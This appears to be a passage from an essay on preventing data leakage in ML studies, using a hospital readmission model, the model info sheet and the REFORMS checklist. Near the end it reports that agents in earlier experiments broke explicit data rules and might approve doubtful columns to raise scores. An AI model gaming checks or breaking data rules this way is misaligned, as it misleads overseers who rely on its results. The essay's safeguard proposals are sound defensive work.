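The next declaration determines how to split the data. *Future Data Leakage in (subset of) MIMIC-IV Readmission EHR Dataset* (2025), a blog post about a readmission competition, points out that hospital stays can be related because they involve the same patient or a shared event, such as a disaster or an epidemic. In this example, the hospital will use the model on returning patients, so the same person may appear in the 2024 training set and the 2025 test set. The checker only has to confirm that the training data predates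 the test data.

The training labels must also be known by the time of the first test prediction. If a patient went home on 20 December 2024, nobody can know until 19 January 2025 whether they stayed out of hospital for 30 days. If the first test prediction is on 1 January, the checker should reject training rows with discharges after 2 December, because the 30 days would not yet be over.

If the hospital instead claimed that the model worked for patients who were not in its training data, the checker would have to reject any patient number that appeared in both sets. Whoever writes the declaration has to decide which claim the hospital wants to make.

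The checker can use the declared population to examine the steps that remove rows. Leaving out patients who died in hospital is legitimate, because their deaths are known when the prediction is made. An agent might also remove patients who died within 30 days of going home, reasoning that they couldn't return. The checker can flag this step because it uses a date after discharge. A person still has to decide how to count these patients, and whether the patients from 2025 resemble those the hospital will treat later.

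Even specialists find it hard to judge whether a test set is representative. According to DataEval's documentation, when researchers rebuilt two standard image test sets by following the original procedures, models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new sets.

The checker traces each input back to its source columns and compares them with the list of allowed columns. This is safer than using a list of forbidden columns, because any column nobody has considered is excluded. The patient number, for instance, is needed to check the split but isn't on the list of allowed inputs. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues warn that patients from the same hospital may have similar numbers, so a model can learn that certain numbers belong to a cancer hospital.

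A task also needs a rule about using outside data. Some contestants in Kaggle's Titanic competition scored 100% by looking up who had survived, according to the blog post *The Many Faces of Data Leakage*.

The limit on test evaluations is the easiest declaration to enforce. The hospital keeps the labels for 2025, and its own software scores the agent's final program once. Someone still has to decide whether a program that failed because of a bug gets another attempt. The hospital should also withhold the other columns for 2025 until the final evaluation, because in real use the agent would not have next year's patient data when it built the model. Contest organisers may let contestants use the unlabelled test data.

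### Forms that researchers fill in

Researchers can make such judgements explicit with Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet. Its 21 questions help them argue that the test data had no influence on training, that every feature is legitimate, and that the test set represents the population the claim is about. One argument can justify a whole group of features, such as a person's location history. Kapoor and Narayanan say that most papers in machine-learning-based science make none of these three arguments.

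They tried the sheets on the four faulty civil-war papers and concluded that answering the questions would have revealed every leak they had found. But they already knew about the errors, and the original researchers might have answered the same questions wrongly without noticing the problem.

The REFORMS checklist covers more of the research process, with 32 items in eight groups. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on it. Several items correspond to the hospital's declarations:

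| Declaration | What REFORMS asks researchers to report |
|---|---|
| Target population | The population in the claim, why the data represents it, and which samples they excluded |
| Unit of the claim | How they dealt with duplicates and related rows in the training and test sets |
| Columns allowed | Why each input is legitimate for the task |
| Use of the test set | How they evaluated the models and selected the ones they report |

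The guidelines have no item on when the prediction is made, although a good justification of each input would have to mention it. They also ask researchers to distinguish the number of people from the number of rows when one person can appear in several rows. A reader could then notice the risk of group leakage without needing any code.

The main objection to both forms is that an author's statement doesn't verify the code. A researcher can sincerely write that preprocessing used only the training data even though the code does something else. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that nobody can check the answers without the code, data and computing environment, and that wrong answers may falsely reassure reviewers. They reply that a precise statement is at least easier to challenge than no statement.

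The objection is supported by evidence on another kind of promise. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had said they would share their data on request. Researchers asked for the data and failed to get it for 93% of the papers.

Checklists can still change what people disclose. About half of the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce the results. The following year, the organisers introduced a checklist that recommended including them, and the share rose to over 75%. Having the code and data makes other checks possible, but the increase doesn't show that the papers contained fewer leaks, and the checklist may not have caused all of it. In the newsletter article *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the developers of REFORMS say that a checklist is far from enough.

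Agents make the objection more serious, because an agent can fill in all 32 items in seconds without checking anything. Its answers would be more useful in a form that a program can test. If the agent answers "We kept each patient's data together" and also names the patient column and saves the split, a program can compare the patient IDs on each side. A program can't test "each feature is legitimate" in the same way, so that answer needs a reason and a source.

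### Can a language model write the declarations?

A language model has much of the general knowledge needed for these judgements. It can recognise lisinopril as a blood-pressure drug, and it can read the documentation for hundreds of columns faster than a person. In Varga's test, models also inferred from a paper's description that the same people were probably in both the training and test sets.

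Clear declarations would probably help automated reviewers too. In Dong's test, naming the exact deliverable helped. But Dong wrote that description, so the test doesn't show that a model could have written it.

Some facts needed to detect a leak aren't in the files. Someone with medical knowledge may know that hospitals often assign billing codes after discharge, but would still have to find out when the clerks at a particular hospital enter them. A model may assume that the hospital does what is typical elsewhere, and its answer will look the same as one based on the hospital's records.

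If the same agent writes the declarations and the program, one mistake can affect both. An agent that wrongly assumes the discharge code is available will approve the column and use it, and the program will pass the check. A second language model might catch the error, but it could easily make the same assumption if it has only the same files. An agent working towards a high score also has a reason to approve doubtful columns, and agents in several experiments described earlier broke explicit rules about data.

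No experiment appears to measure how often language models get such declarations right. Researchers could run a fairly simple one using datasets whose owners have recorded when each column becomes available and how the prediction will be used. They would give a model the column names and ordinary documentation, then compare its declarations with the owners' records. They should count confident wrong answers separately from responses stating that the files don't contain the answer, because only the wrong answers would let a leak through unnoticed.

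Until someone has done this, it seems reasonable to let a language model draft the declarations and have a person confirm them. The language model should write the draft before the agent sees any scores, and either cite a source for each answer or mark it as unknown. Columns marked as unknown would stay out of the trained model until someone resolved them, as in LEAP's strict setting. The system should also record any later change to the declarations, so that an agent can't quietly approve a column because it raises the score.

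A program can help decide which questions to ask first by training the model with and without the doubtful columns. A large difference in score, like the one for the ventilator, makes a question urgent but doesn't answer it. The program should remove related columns together. Removing lisinopril alone from the blood-pressure model might barely change the score, because the other four drugs could identify many of the same patients.
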